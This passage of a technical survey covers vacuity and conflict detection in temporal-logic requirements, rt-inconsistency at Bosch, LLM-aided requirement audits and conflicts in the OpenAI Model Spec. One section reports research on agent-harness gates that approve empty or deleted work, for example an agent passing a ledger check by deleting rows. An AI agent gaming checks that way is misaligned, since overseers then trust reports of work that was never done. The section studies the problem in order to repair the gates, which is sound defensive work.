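The method above replaces one occurrence at a time. Testing whether a requirement depends on $o$ at all means replacing every occurrence of $o$ together, and their polarities may differ. For example, the new requirement $\mathsf{G}(o \to \mathsf{X}\,o)$ means that the door, once unlocked, stays unlocked. Its first $o$ is negative and its second is positive, so no single constant is the hardest replacement for both. Replacing both with "true" gives a formula that holds in every system, and so does replacing both with "false". Testing with constants alone would therefore classify this requirement as vacuous for every door, although it restricts what the door may do.

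Returning to the original definition, which considers every formula as a replacement, gives unstable answers, as Armoni and colleagues showed in 2003. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe the weaknesses in detail. Suppose that neither alarm ever sounds and the controller always keeps the door unlocked. Nothing in this model ever changes, so any LTL formula $\psi$ about the door and the alarms has the same value at every step, and $\mathsf{G}(\psi \to \mathsf{X}\,\psi)$ always holds. The requirement therefore counts as vacuous.

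Adding a blinking light with no connection to the door changes the answer. "If the light is on, it is on at the next step" is false, so the requirement no longer counts as vacuous, although the door behaves as before. Extending the logic can have the same effect. With an operator for "at the previous step", one can write a formula that means "this is the first step". It is true at step 0 and false at step 1, so the requirement fails with this replacement too.

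Armoni and colleagues replaced the subformula with a new variable $x$ that can be true or false at each step regardless of everything else. A requirement is vacuous only if it holds for every possible sequence of values of $x$. Since $x$ can be true at one step and false at the next, $\mathsf{G}(x \to \mathsf{X}\,x)$ fails, so the door requirement is never vacuous in $o$. For LTL, a model checker can treat $x$ as an extra input, so the check is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking.

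Gurfinkel and Chechik found that this definition, too, becomes unstable in logics such as CTL that distinguish between paths. They use a formula stating that the next value of $p$ is always settled in advance:

$$\mathsf{AG}\big((\mathsf{AX}\,p) \vee (\mathsf{AX}\,\neg p)\big).$$

In a model with a single state that leads back to itself, every step has only one possible successor, so the next value of any $x$ is settled and the formula counts as vacuous in $p$. Splitting the state into two identical copies, with a choice between them, gives a model that no temporal formula can distinguish from the first. But $x$ can now be true in one copy and false in the other, so the formula is no longer vacuous.

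Their own definition, bisimulation vacuity, requires the formula to hold for every choice of $x$ in every model that behaves the same way as the original. This removes the instability, but detecting bisimulation vacuity is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so it takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas ordinary CTL model checking takes polynomial time. For CTL\*, a richer logic that includes both CTL and LTL, detection is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

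Ordinary model checking is enough to detect a vacuous pass for formulas that quantify only over all paths. These include all LTL requirements, such as the door's, and for them the new definition agrees with that of Armoni and colleagues. All the definitions also agree when the part being checked occurs only once. The choice of definition therefore matters mainly for requirements in which the same condition appears several times, or that require something to be possible.

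### Are most warnings harmless?

A more practical objection to vacuity detection is that engineers dismiss many of the warnings. Ben-David and Kupferman take an example from Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel in which a traffic light must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches, $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{car} \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{green})$. Many lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting, so the requirement holds even with "true" in place of $\mathit{car}$, and the tool issues a warning.

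Engineers often apply one standard set of requirements to many kinds of system, and the conditional version is right for traffic lights in general, even if it could be considered too weak for such a light. Users who see too many warnings like this may start to ignore all of them, including those that indicate real faults. Ben-David and Kupferman mention that, for this reason, some tools report only certain kinds of vacuity.

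IBM found that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem, but its algorithm made only one replacement per requirement. For the traffic light, it would have replaced $\mathit{green}$ and left $\mathit{car}$ alone, so the harmless warning would not have appeared. The finding therefore doesn't extend to later, more thorough checks.

Ben-David and Kupferman rank the warnings. For each altered formula that holds in the system, they compute the probability that it would hold in a random trace, where a fair coin decides at each step whether each basic statement is true. The lower this probability, the more surprising it is that the formula holds in the system, and the higher the warning ranks. A warning that no car ever approaches goes to the top of the list, because the probability of this in a random trace is 0. The harmless warning that the light is green infinitely often has probability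 1 and goes to the bottom.

This simple version can't rank the door's warnings, because $\mathsf{G}\,\neg l$ and $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,\neg o$ both have probability 0. Any formula that starts with $\mathsf{G}$ has probability 0 or 1, so Ben-David and Kupferman suggest removing the outer $\mathsf{G}$ and measuring how far the replacement lowers the probability of the rest. For $R_2$, the remaining formula $l \to \mathsf{X}\,\neg o$ fails only if $l$ is true now and $o$ is true next, so its probability is $3/4$. The altered versions, $\neg l$ and $\mathsf{X}\,\neg o$, each have probability $1/2$, a drop of $1/4$, so the warnings still tie.

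A tie is reasonable for the door because a permanently locked door can satisfy $R_1$ only if the fire alarm never sounds, so $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,\neg o$ is a serious warning too. The method separates warnings better when the response may come at any later time. For the traffic light, replacing the response causes a drop of $1/2$, while replacing the trigger causes none.

A real intruder alarm sounds far less often than a fair coin lands heads, and using realistic frequencies would make this ranking worse. Suppose the alarm sounds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step, while the door is still equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The drop for $\neg l$ is then only $\epsilon/2$, compared with $(1-\epsilon)/2$ for $\mathsf{X}\,\neg o$. The warning that the intruder alarm never sounds would rank last because intruders are rare.

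Computing the exact probability for an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, so it may take exponential time. Ben-David and Kupferman also give an estimate that can be computed in time proportional to the formula's length. It treats the parts of a formula as independent, so it can miss a contradiction between them. For example, it gives "$p$ and not $p$" a probability of $1/4$ when the true value is 0. It then gives a probability of 1 to this impossible event eventually happening, and so may put a serious warning near the bottom of the list. Ben-David and Kupferman consider such cases rare and expect that replacing the contradictory part separately will reveal the problem. Their evidence for the ranking as a whole is a set of worked examples in which it agrees with their own sense of which warnings matter.

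### Checks on AI agents that pass when the work is missing

Vacuous checks also occur in the software that supervises AI agents. An agent harness is the program that runs an agent, gives it tools and decides when a task is finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness in which a task counts as done only after an independent check, called a gate, approves the result. The paper calls a gate vacuous if it would give approval even if the agent's work were absent or empty. An agent can satisfy such a gate by deleting the file it was supposed to correct.

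One of their gates checked the repair of a financial ledger by requiring debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger passes, because both totals are zero and there is no transaction without a category. The second condition has the same structure as the door's requirements: *if* something is a transaction in the ledger, it has a category. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

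Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It used the names in a reference file of known law reports both to find citations in a document and to check them. It therefore could not find a citation to a report missing from the file, and an invented case in the document passed unchecked. Invented citations are especially likely to name a report that the file lacks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured such failures by deliberately damaging finished work and submitting it to the gates. They did this for 57 of the 69 tasks in their catalogue and found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. They class all 47 as vacuity, but that count includes two gates that rejected good work and 11 that reported a rejection as a failure of the gate itself. In the other 34 cases, a gate accepted bad work, 14 of them after a partial repair.

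After further repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged results. This was weak evidence that the gates worked, because the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore stopped changing the gates and tried new kinds of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such files (23.3%, 95% confidence interval about 14% to 35%). In ten of the 14 cases, the gate checked every item in a collection that was now empty. Three others were documents with all the required headings and no text beneath them.

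They also searched the 2,811 test functions for their own software and found 14 vacuous ones. Three were security tests that still passed after the researchers disabled tool registration, since "no tool takes a filesystem path" is true when there are no tools. That is only 0.5%, but one of the researchers had written one of the 14 that same day, after spending hours fixing this kind of error elsewhere. These figures all come from one team's gates and tests, so the rates in other harnesses may be quite different.

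The remedy is to check that the work exists before checking its properties. The ledger gate now keeps a list of the original transactions and rejects any ledger that is missing one. Requiring only that the ledger be non-empty would still let the agent delete the awkward rows. However, a gate that requires too much will reject legitimate work.

Vacuity detection in model checking alters the requirement, whereas the researchers altered the work submitted to the gate and kept the gate the same. Their method is closer to what Purandare and Somenzi call coverage, a measure of how many changes to a system would make some requirement fail. It suits agents because the agent controls the file that the gate will inspect. A gate that has handled every earlier ledger correctly may still fail when an agent submits an empty one.

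### Conflicts that vacuity detection misses

A vacuity warning shows that part of a requirement went untested in a particular model, but not whether the requirement conflicts with another one. Suppose the fire alarm and the intruder alarm each sound in some traces of the door's world model, but never at the same time. The sensible controller satisfies both requirements. All four altered formulas in the table above fail, so the model checker produces an interesting witness for each and no warnings. Yet $R_1$ and $R_2$ will conflict the first time both alarms sound together in the building.

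A warning also does not imply a conflict. In the model with no working intruder sensor, $R_2$ produces a warning, but a rule that the door should *unlock* after an intruder alarm would produce the same one. That rule is compatible with $R_1$.

An engineer can make the coincidence visible by writing a joint requirement for the two triggers. $R_1$ and $R_2$ together imply

$$\mathsf{G}\big((f \wedge l) \to \mathsf{X}(o \wedge \neg o)\big).$$

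If the model never contains a double alarm, this formula holds, and a vacuity check on it gives a warning. But the check would also give a warning for any two triggers that never coincide, even if their responses were compatible. With 40 conditional requirements, there are 780 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more requirements.

An engineer can identify dangerous pairs of rules from the responses they require, before anyone has built a controller or a world model. With the actual rules, the joint response is $o \wedge \neg o$, which is never true, so the joint requirement can hold only vacuously, whatever the controller or building. If both rules unlocked the door, the joint response would be $o$, and a controller could satisfy the joint requirement non-vacuously in a building where both alarms sometimes sound together.

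## How are contradictions found before there is a system, and how common are they?

The text of $R_1$ and $R_2$ shows that they require opposite responses. But *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, by Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, points out that comparing the responses of two rules can suggest conflicts that never happen and miss real ones. A third requirement may keep the two triggers from ever coinciding, which prevents the conflict. And some real conflicts involve an unconditional rule, which has no trigger to compare. A reliable check therefore has to consider all the requirements together.

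The simplest such check is for satisfiability, and it needs neither a controller nor a world model. For LTL, this problem is PSPACE-complete. The check detects outright contradictions, such as the one between the fire code and the insurer, but it passes the door's two alarm rules, since both hold if neither alarm ever sounds. Researchers have therefore developed stricter checks that still use only the requirements.

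### Inherent vacuity

Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, apply the idea of vacuity to a specification that has no system yet. They call a formula $\varphi$ inherently vacuous if it has a subformula $\psi$ for which

$$\varphi \;\equiv\; \forall x.\,\varphi[\psi \leftarrow x].$$

The right-hand side is the condition Armoni and colleagues use for vacuity in a model, with a freely varying $x$ in place of $\psi$. It is at least as strong as $\varphi$. If the two are equivalent, $\psi$ contributes nothing to $\varphi$.

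Suppose the fire code, $\mathsf{G}\,o$, is already in force when the fire officer adds $R_1$. The combined specification is $\mathsf{G}\,o \wedge \mathsf{G}(f \to \mathsf{X}\,o)$. Replacing $f$ with $x$ doesn't change the formula's meaning, because the fire code already requires the door to be unlocked at every step. The formula is therefore inherently vacuous, and $R_1$ holds vacuously in every system that satisfies both rules.

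Fisman and colleagues prove that, in general, a formula is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. One direction is immediate, since equivalent formulas hold in the same systems. For the other, suppose that for each part of $\varphi$, some system satisfies $\varphi$ and that part matters in it. In a single system that can start as any of these, all traces satisfy $\varphi$ and every part of $\varphi$ matters, so the system satisfies $\varphi$ non-vacuously. A specification that passes the check is therefore satisfied by at least one system in which every part of it matters.

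An unsatisfiable specification always fails the vacuity check. The variable $x$ can take whatever values $\psi$ would have had, so any trace that satisfies the stricter version also satisfies $\varphi$. If no trace satisfies $\varphi$, then none satisfies the stricter version, and the two are equivalent whichever part $\psi$ is. If $\psi$ is the whole of $\varphi$, the replacement gives $\forall x.\,x$, which is false, so $\varphi$ is vacuous in this respect exactly when it is equivalent to "false". The description in terms of systems gives the same answer, because when no system satisfies $\varphi$, it is trivially true that every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. A vacuity check would flag every part of an unsatisfiable specification and so would not help locate the contradiction, which is a good reason to check satisfiability first.

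Whether the door's original pair is inherently vacuous depends on what counts as a system. If a system may be any set of traces, $R_1 \wedge R_2$ is not inherently vacuous, because some systems satisfy it and make use of both rules. Those systems control the alarms as well as the door and never let both alarms sound at once. Fisman and colleagues also give a version of the definition for systems that must accept every input. No such system satisfies $R_1 \wedge R_2$, so the argument about unsatisfiable specifications applies again and the pair is inherently vacuous. Checking this version takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like checking realizability, whereas checking the simpler version needs only polynomial space.

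Inherent vacuity often arises when several people write parts of one specification. In an example from Fisman and colleagues, one person requires that an event eventually follow whenever the system is in mode 1, another requires the same for mode 2, and a third states that the system is always in one of the two modes. Together these mean that the event happens infinitely often whatever the mode, which none of the three may have realised. Small mistakes also cause inherent vacuity. A novice who wants an error signal to stay on once it comes on can easily write a formula that means only "if there is an error, there is an error".

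Fisman and colleagues mention a real hardware block with 50 formulas, in which an earlier team found that 9 formulas in one set of 17 were redundant, meaning that the rest of the specification already implied each one. Fisman and colleagues don't conclude that engineers should always delete such formulas. The engineers who wrote the two-mode specification may want to keep the longer form because they plan to refine each mode separately.

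Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, looked for vacuities in specifications written in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL from which tools can construct controllers efficiently. They report that vacuities are common in benchmarks from the literature and that removing them can make construction considerably faster. Their tool computes a "vacuity core", which narrows down the cause of a vacuity. Benchmarks often come from research projects, so these results are weaker evidence about industrial specifications.

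For requirements on physical signals, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) extends the check to formulas with time limits. It also describes how a tool can miss a vacuity if it treats numerical conditions as unrelated statements. For example, such a tool would treat "speed above 100" and "speed above 80" as independent, although the first implies the second.

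### Requirements that lead to a dead end

A satisfiable specification can still allow a finite course of events that meets every requirement so far, but after which every possible continuation breaks at least one. In *rt-Inconsistency*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) call a set of requirements with time limits rt-inconsistent if it has this fault ("rt" stands for real-time).

Formally, an interpretation specifies which basic statements are true at each moment of continuous time. The set $\varphi$ is rt-inconsistent if some interpretation $I$ satisfies $\varphi$ up to some time $t$, but no interpretation that agrees with $I$ up to $t$ satisfies $\varphi$ forever.

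Their example concerns infrared lamps in a car and a diagnostic request that tests them:

- If the request is set, the lamps come on within 10 seconds.
- If the request is set, the lamps stay off for the next 6 seconds.

A short request causes no conflict. If it lasts from second 4 to second 5, the lamps must be off until second 11 and on by second 14, which leaves three seconds to switch them on. If the request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must still be on by second 14, but the 6-second rule keeps them off until second 16. No rule has been broken by second 14, and every continuation after that breaks one. In general, the rules conflict if a request is active more than four seconds after the first one began and the lamps have not yet come on.

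The door's rules have the same fault. If both alarms sound at step 0, neither rule is broken yet, but no step 1 can satisfy both.

Post and colleagues suggest two kinds of repair. One is to delete or weaken a rule, for instance by applying the 6-second rule only if there was no request in the previous 10 seconds. The other is to add rules that a request lasts at most 3 seconds and that at least 10 seconds pass before the next one. They therefore place rt-inconsistency between inconsistency, where the specification contains too much, and incompleteness, where it contains too little. But the added rules restrict the request, and a lamp controller may be unable to affect when a mechanic plugs in a diagnostic tool. In that case the added rules are assumptions, like $A_1$ for the door.

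To find such faults automatically, their program translates each requirement into an automaton with clocks and runs all the automata in parallel. It then uses the model checker UPPAAL to search for a deadlock, a reachable state from which time cannot advance. If it finds one, the program returns the sequence of events that leads to it. For the lamps, this can be either a request that lasts too long or a second request that comes too soon. The worst-case running time is exponential.

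The definition of rt-consistency does not distinguish what the environment controls from what the system controls, so a specification can be rt-consistent without being realizable. Suppose the door must be unlocked exactly when the fire alarm will sound at the next step, $\mathsf{G}(o \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}\,f)$. Any finite course of events can continue, because the next value of $f$ can be whatever the rule requires. However, no policy succeeds, because a controller can't foresee alarms. A specification can also be realizable without being rt-consistent if its dead ends follow only from the system's own choices, since a policy can avoid them.

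### A contradiction that isn't one

Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, illustrate ordinary inconsistency with two rules about how long the diagnostic request must hold once it holds: at least 5 seconds, and at most 3 seconds. They state that no system satisfies both. That doesn't follow from the formal definitions, though it seems obvious.

In those definitions, a requirement forbids a sequence of phases. Write $T$ for "the request is set", $\lceil T \rceil$ for a phase of non-zero length during which $T$ is true, and $\ell$ for the length of a phase. A semicolon separates one phase from the next, and "true" stands for a phase, possibly empty, in which anything may happen. The two rules then become

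$$T_{\geq 5} = \neg(\mathit{true}\,;\lceil \neg T \rceil\,;\lceil T \rceil \wedge \ell < 5\,;\lceil \neg T \rceil\,;\mathit{true})$$

$$T_{\leq 3} = \neg(\mathit{true}\,;\lceil T \rceil \wedge \ell > 3\,;\mathit{true}).$$

The formula for $T_{\leq 3}$ appears in the 2011 paper, and $T_{\geq 5}$ follows the pattern of that paper's rule about the gap between requests. Each rule forbids a sequence that contains a phase in which $T$ is true. A system that never sets the request signal has no such phase, so it satisfies both rules, and the pair is consistent.

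The pair is rt-inconsistent, however. Suppose the request starts at second 4. At second 5, neither rule has been broken, but every continuation will break one. If the request ends before second 9, it breaks $T_{\geq 5}$, and if it lasts beyond second 7, it breaks $T_{\leq 3}$. $T_{\geq 5}$ is also vacuous within the pair, because with $T_{\leq 3}$ in force it amounts to the simpler rule that the request never comes on.

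Post and Hoenicke's verdict would be right if something else guaranteed that the request occurs. Adding the requirement $\mathsf{F}(\neg T \wedge \mathsf{F}\,T)$, that the signal is off at some moment and on at a later one, makes the set unsatisfiable. No policy works, either, if the request is an input that the system has to accept. Readers probably assume one of these conditions when they read the word "once", but the formula includes neither.

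The slip doesn't affect the study's results, which a program computed from the formulas, but it helps explain them. Even two rules that most readers would call contradictory pass the consistency check, and only the stricter check finds the problem.

### What manual reviews missed at Bosch

Post and Hoenicke tested all three checks on requirements for car components at Bosch, where Post worked. They took projects from five areas, including driver assistance and engine control, and asked the responsible engineers for representative sets of requirements. They received 16 sets of 9 to 81 requirements each, all of which had already been manually reviewed. They rewrote the requirements in a restricted form of English, which took two to three minutes per requirement, and a program translated the result into logic.

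The program showed that 14 sets were consistent and ran out of memory on the other two. Seven of the 14 consistent sets were rt-inconsistent. The vacuity check finished on 13 sets and found a fault in one. The rate of one half is very imprecise, since even a random sample of 14 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 77%, and this sample was not random. But the conflicts were clearly not rare, and the consistency check detected none of them.

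The conflicts were also hard to remove. Some sets needed up to ten rounds of repair, because the check kept finding another dead end after the researchers thought they had solved the problem. For one set of ten requirements, the repair deleted two, changed five and added seven. Three of the faulty sets were among the smallest, so length alone doesn't explain why reviewers missed the conflicts.

*Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) traces the one vacuity to an ambiguous sentence. One requirement gave the accelerator pedal's value as "between 0 and 100", and someone had formalised this as excluding 0 and 100. Another required regeneration to start when the driver brakes with the pedal at 0, a condition that could then never be met. More than 60 requirements separated the two in the document. Correcting the range took about half an hour.

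Testing can miss dead ends too. Langenfeld and colleagues describe what happens when two parts of a program implement conflicting rules. Both parts write to the same variable, and its final value depends on which runs last. The program behaves correctly most of the time and fails only when the triggers arrive with unlucky timing.

Langenfeld and colleagues later built a faster tool and applied it to specifications for ten Bosch devices, with 26 to 701 requirements each. Eight of the ten had rt-inconsistencies, 300 in all, and three had vacuous requirements, nine in all. Bosch classed 100 of the roughly 310 findings as major issues, even though people had reviewed the requirements several times. The rest had not yet been classified, and newer requirements had already replaced the ones they concerned. One set of requirements in the wider study was plainly inconsistent, a defect Post and Hoenicke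 had not found in their sample.

The tool is faster partly because it doesn't check every combination. It looks for dead ends in each pair of real-time requirements, taken together with all the requirements that have no time limits. It can therefore miss a conflict that needs three real-time requirements. Nineteen of the checks ran out of time. The tool found no rt-inconsistencies in the largest specification, which has 701 requirements, but this doesn't prove that there are none.

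Nine vacuous requirements out of 1,833 is about 0.5%, far below the 20% of specifications that passed vacuously in IBM's first verification runs. Much of this gap is expected, because IBM's figure counts requirements that were vacuous in one particular design, while the 0.5% counts only those that are vacuous in *every* system that meets the whole set. Reviewers at Bosch had probably also removed many vacuities already, as Post and colleagues suspect. A specification with almost no inherent vacuity can still produce many vacuous passes when it is checked against a world model.

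### Requirements translated by a language model

Much of the work at Bosch was translating English into logic, which language models can now do. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They then used the SMT solver Z3 to check whether all the requirements can hold together, whether each trigger can occur, whether each requirement can be violated, and whether the other requirements already imply it.

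The 64 requirements were consistent and every trigger was possible given basic facts about the machine, but two requirements were redundant. One requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Under another requirement, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the alarm's trigger can't occur if that requirement holds. The second redundant requirement is similar. It covers dialysis fluid whose conductivity is out of range, but another requires the conductivity to be in range.

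Hall and Eiers class these two requirements as redundant rather than vacuous because their vacuity check considers each trigger without the other requirements. Both are vacuous within the set under the definition that Post and colleagues use. The label matters because an engineer may delete a redundant requirement as harmless. Here, that would remove the response to a fault only because another requirement rules the fault out. If that other requirement describes the patient or the fluid supply, the software can't make it true.

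The audit would miss the conflict between the door's rules. It has no operators for time, so the rules would become $f \to o$ and $l \to \neg o$, both about the same moment. They would pass because they can hold together, each trigger is possible, each rule can be broken, and neither implies the other. Finding the conflict would require a fifth solver query, which adds $f \wedge l$ to the requirements and checks whether everything can still hold.

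Hall and Eiers also show that a consistency check reveals little about other errors. They introduced one defect at a time into the requirements, such as a changed threshold or the opposite control action, and all 64 altered sets remained consistent. In one case, the original rule required the machine to disconnect and sound an alarm when the fluid was too cold, and the altered rule required the opposite. Comparing each altered rule with the original revealed 63 of the 64 defects, but this requires a correct original.

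Translation adds another source of error. When the model translated each of the 64 requirements five times, 12 of them received translations with at least two different meanings. For example, the document gives one air-detection threshold for flows of "0 to 200" millilitres per minute and another for "200 to 400", and the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200. The same kind of ambiguity disabled the accelerator-pedal rule at Bosch. A verdict of "consistent" therefore applies to one reading of the text, and another reading may contain a conflict.

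The studies measure different things, so the counts in this table are not rates of a single fault:

| Study | Material | Outright contradictions | Conflicts in some situations | Vacuity or redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post and Hoenicke | 16 sets for car components | None in 14 sets | 7 of 14 sets | 1 of 13 sets |
| Langenfeld and colleagues | Specifications for 10 car devices | 1 set in the wider study | 8 of 10 sets | 3 of 10 sets |
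| Hall and Eiers | 64 dialysis requirements | None | No check | 2 of 64 requirements |

### Conflicts in the OpenAI Model Spec

Developers of language models also write specifications, but in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how the company's models should behave. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a system called VeriSpec to search it for conflicts. VeriSpec keeps the rules in English, because translating them into logic tends to lose the differences between "must", "should" and "may". Its verifier is a language model, Claude Opus 5.

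Each rule $r_i$ has an authority level $A_i$, a precondition $P_i$ (its trigger) and a postcondition $Q_i$ (the behaviour it requires). Two rules are inconsistent if

$$\exists s.\; A_i = A_j \,\wedge\, P_i(s, C_{ij}) \,\wedge\, P_j(s, C_{ij}) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{UNSAT}\big(Q_i(s, C_{ij}),\, Q_j(s, C_{ij})\big).$$

Here $s$ is a situation that could realistically arise, and $C_{ij}$ is the surrounding text that affects how to read the two rules, such as exceptions and worked examples. UNSAT means no response satisfies both postconditions. The authority levels have to match because the Model Spec already settles conflicts between levels in favour of the higher one.

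This is the same problem as the door's, with $s$ corresponding to the double alarm. The Model Spec as a whole may be satisfiable, since most conversations don't trigger both rules. But users can send whatever they like, so they can trigger both.

Xie and colleagues split the release of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules. That makes over 80,000 pairs, most of them about unrelated behaviour, so they grouped related rules into 32 clusters and had the verifier examine each cluster five times. To report a conflict, the verifier had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, and argue that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. It reported 13 candidates. Two reviewers judged each one and accepted five (38.5%):

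- **Code:** A user wants comments added to a program that contains a syntax error, with only code in the reply. One rule forbids changes that the user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs.
- **Legal omissions:** Local law requires the model to leave something out and also forbids it to mention the omission. The model has to obey the law, but it also has to tell the user what the law made it omit.
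- **Fiction:** A user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. One rule calls for a clear statement that such abuses are wrong, and another tells the model not to impose a view on creative work.
- **Translation:** A developer's software needs a translation, without comment, of a sentence that calls Canberra the capital of New Zealand. The model is supposed to point out false premises.
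- **Reassurance:** A parent describes putting a child at risk and asks to hear that they are not a bad mother. One rule allows politeness to protect a user's self-image, and another forbids flattery.

The reassurance case doesn't seem to meet the definition. A rule that says the model *may* be polite permits reassurance without requiring it, so a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. Still, the two passages favor different behavior, and OpenAI may well want to clarify them. The code rule may not meet the definition either, since it says only that code should "typically" run. On a strict reading, then, there are four true inconsistencies, or perhaps three. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began to discuss them internally.

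Requiring a witness made a large difference. When the same model simply listed the inconsistencies it saw in the same clusters, reviewers accepted only three of its 221 reports. In most of the others, the model had overlooked an exception, a worked example or a response that would satisfy both rules. Giving the model the entire document at once worked even less well. Reviewers accepted none of the 9 reports from a coding agent or the 16 from a direct prompt.

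Five is a lower bound on the number of conflicts in the document. VeriSpec doesn't compare rules in different clusters, and its definition of a conflict covers only pairs, so it misses any conflict that arises only when three rules are combined. Xie and colleagues say that the number of candidates had levelled off by the fifth pass, but they stopped there, so a few more passes might have found others.

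### Why disagreement between models is weaker evidence

An earlier approach looks for faults in a specification by watching how models behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They put the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each value, another model scored every response from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the spread of the scores measured disagreement between models. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

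Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. Where the five models disagreed most, a majority of the judges found all five responses non-compliant in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Disagreement is therefore a useful guide to where problems may be. In some of the cases they examined, Zhang and colleagues found principles that conflict, such as assuming that users have good intentions and withholding information that could cause harm.

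Still, an inconsistency means that *no* response complies, and five failed responses can't establish that, because a sixth might have passed. A single passing response is enough to show that the rules can be met in that situation, at least if the judges are right. In about 90% of the cases with the most disagreement, at least one of the five responses passed, so most of the disagreement arose where the Model Spec could be followed.

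Models can disagree for reasons other than a contradiction in the specification. The 12 models come from four companies with different aims and training methods, and even OpenAI's models may have learned from different versions of the Model Spec. A specification may also allow several good answers. In one case, a user who felt in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the judges accepted all the responses.

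Agreement between models doesn't prove that a specification is consistent either. Xie and colleagues note that if every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, there is no disagreement to observe. Agreement can also hide simple violations of the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the Model Spec as requiring models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

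A witness situation avoids these problems because it concerns the text rather than the models. Anyone can take the sentence about Canberra, read the two rules and look for a response that satisfies both. The report is wrong if they find one; otherwise the conflict remains, however any model behaves. OpenAI can also use the sentence to check whether a change to the rules resolves the conflict.

The weak point is the claim that no response is acceptable. In the door example, $o \wedge \neg o$ proves it, but a specification written in prose requires judgment, and judgments differ. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three models' judgments of compliance showed only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Human reviewers rejected eight of VeriSpec's 13 candidates, even though its verifier had supplied a witness and an argument for each.

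## When does no compliant policy exist, and which requirements are to blame?

A program can determine whether any policy satisfies every requirement if the requirements are written in temporal logic and the world model is finite, whereas people have to judge this for rules written in prose. The program treats the specification as a game between the policy and the environment and works out which one can force a win. It returns either a policy that meets all the requirements or a counterstrategy the environment can use to defeat any policy. If the environment wins, further checks can narrow the fault down to a few requirements.

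### A game between system and environment

In early attempts to build programs automatically from temporal formulas, around 1981, researchers treated any satisfiable specification as realizable, according to *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006). They derived the program from an example that satisfied the specification. Such a program works only if the environment cooperates. For the door, a trace in which neither alarm ever sounds satisfies both rules, but a controller built from that trace would have no instructions for a fire.

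In 1988 Rosner and Pnueli argued that a realizable specification should hold against every environment, including a hostile one. At about the same time, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper described specifications as infinite games. In such a game, a strategy for either side is a rule for choosing its next move based on the moves so far, so the system's strategies are its policies.

If a specification is unrealizable, each policy loses to some behaviour of the environment. Different policies might lose to different behaviours, so it doesn't immediately follow that one environment strategy defeats them all. Abadi and colleagues close this gap with a theorem by Donald Martin, which implies that one side always has a winning strategy if the winning traces form a Borel set, as they do for every LTL formula. So if no policy wins, a single counterstrategy defeats every policy, even a policy designed with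 knowledge of it. Abadi and colleagues show that specifications outside this class can leave both sides without a winning strategy, but the examples they know of seem artificial.

### The door's winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a winning policy. For requirements that forbid certain steps, like the door's, one can compute it by repeatedly removing states from which the system can't continue safely. Let $\rho_e$ express which inputs the assumptions allow next, and $\rho_s$ which outputs the requirements allow. For any set of states $Y$, Pnueli defines the controlled predecessor

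$$\mathrm{Pre}(Y) = \{\, s : \forall x'.\;\rho_e(s,x') \to \exists y'.\;\rho_s(s,x',y') \wedge (x',y') \in Y \,\}.$$

A state $s$ belongs to $\mathrm{Pre}(Y)$ if, for every next input $x'$ the environment may choose, the system has a permitted output $y'$ that leads into $Y$. If $Y_0$ is the set of all states and $Y_{k+1} = \mathrm{Pre}(Y_k)$, then $Y_k$ is the set of states from which the system can follow the rules for $k$ more steps. With finitely many states, the sets eventually stop shrinking, and the last one is the winning region.

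A state of the door records whether the fire alarm is sounding, whether the intruder alarm is sounding and whether the door is unlocked, which gives eight states. With only $R_1$ and $R_2$, and no assumptions, the computation takes two rounds:

1. Both alarms are sounding in two of the eight states, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked. From these, no next position of the door satisfies both rules, so $Y_1$ contains the other six states.
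2. From each of those six, the environment may sound both alarms at the next step, which leads to a state outside $Y_1$. So $Y_2$ is empty.

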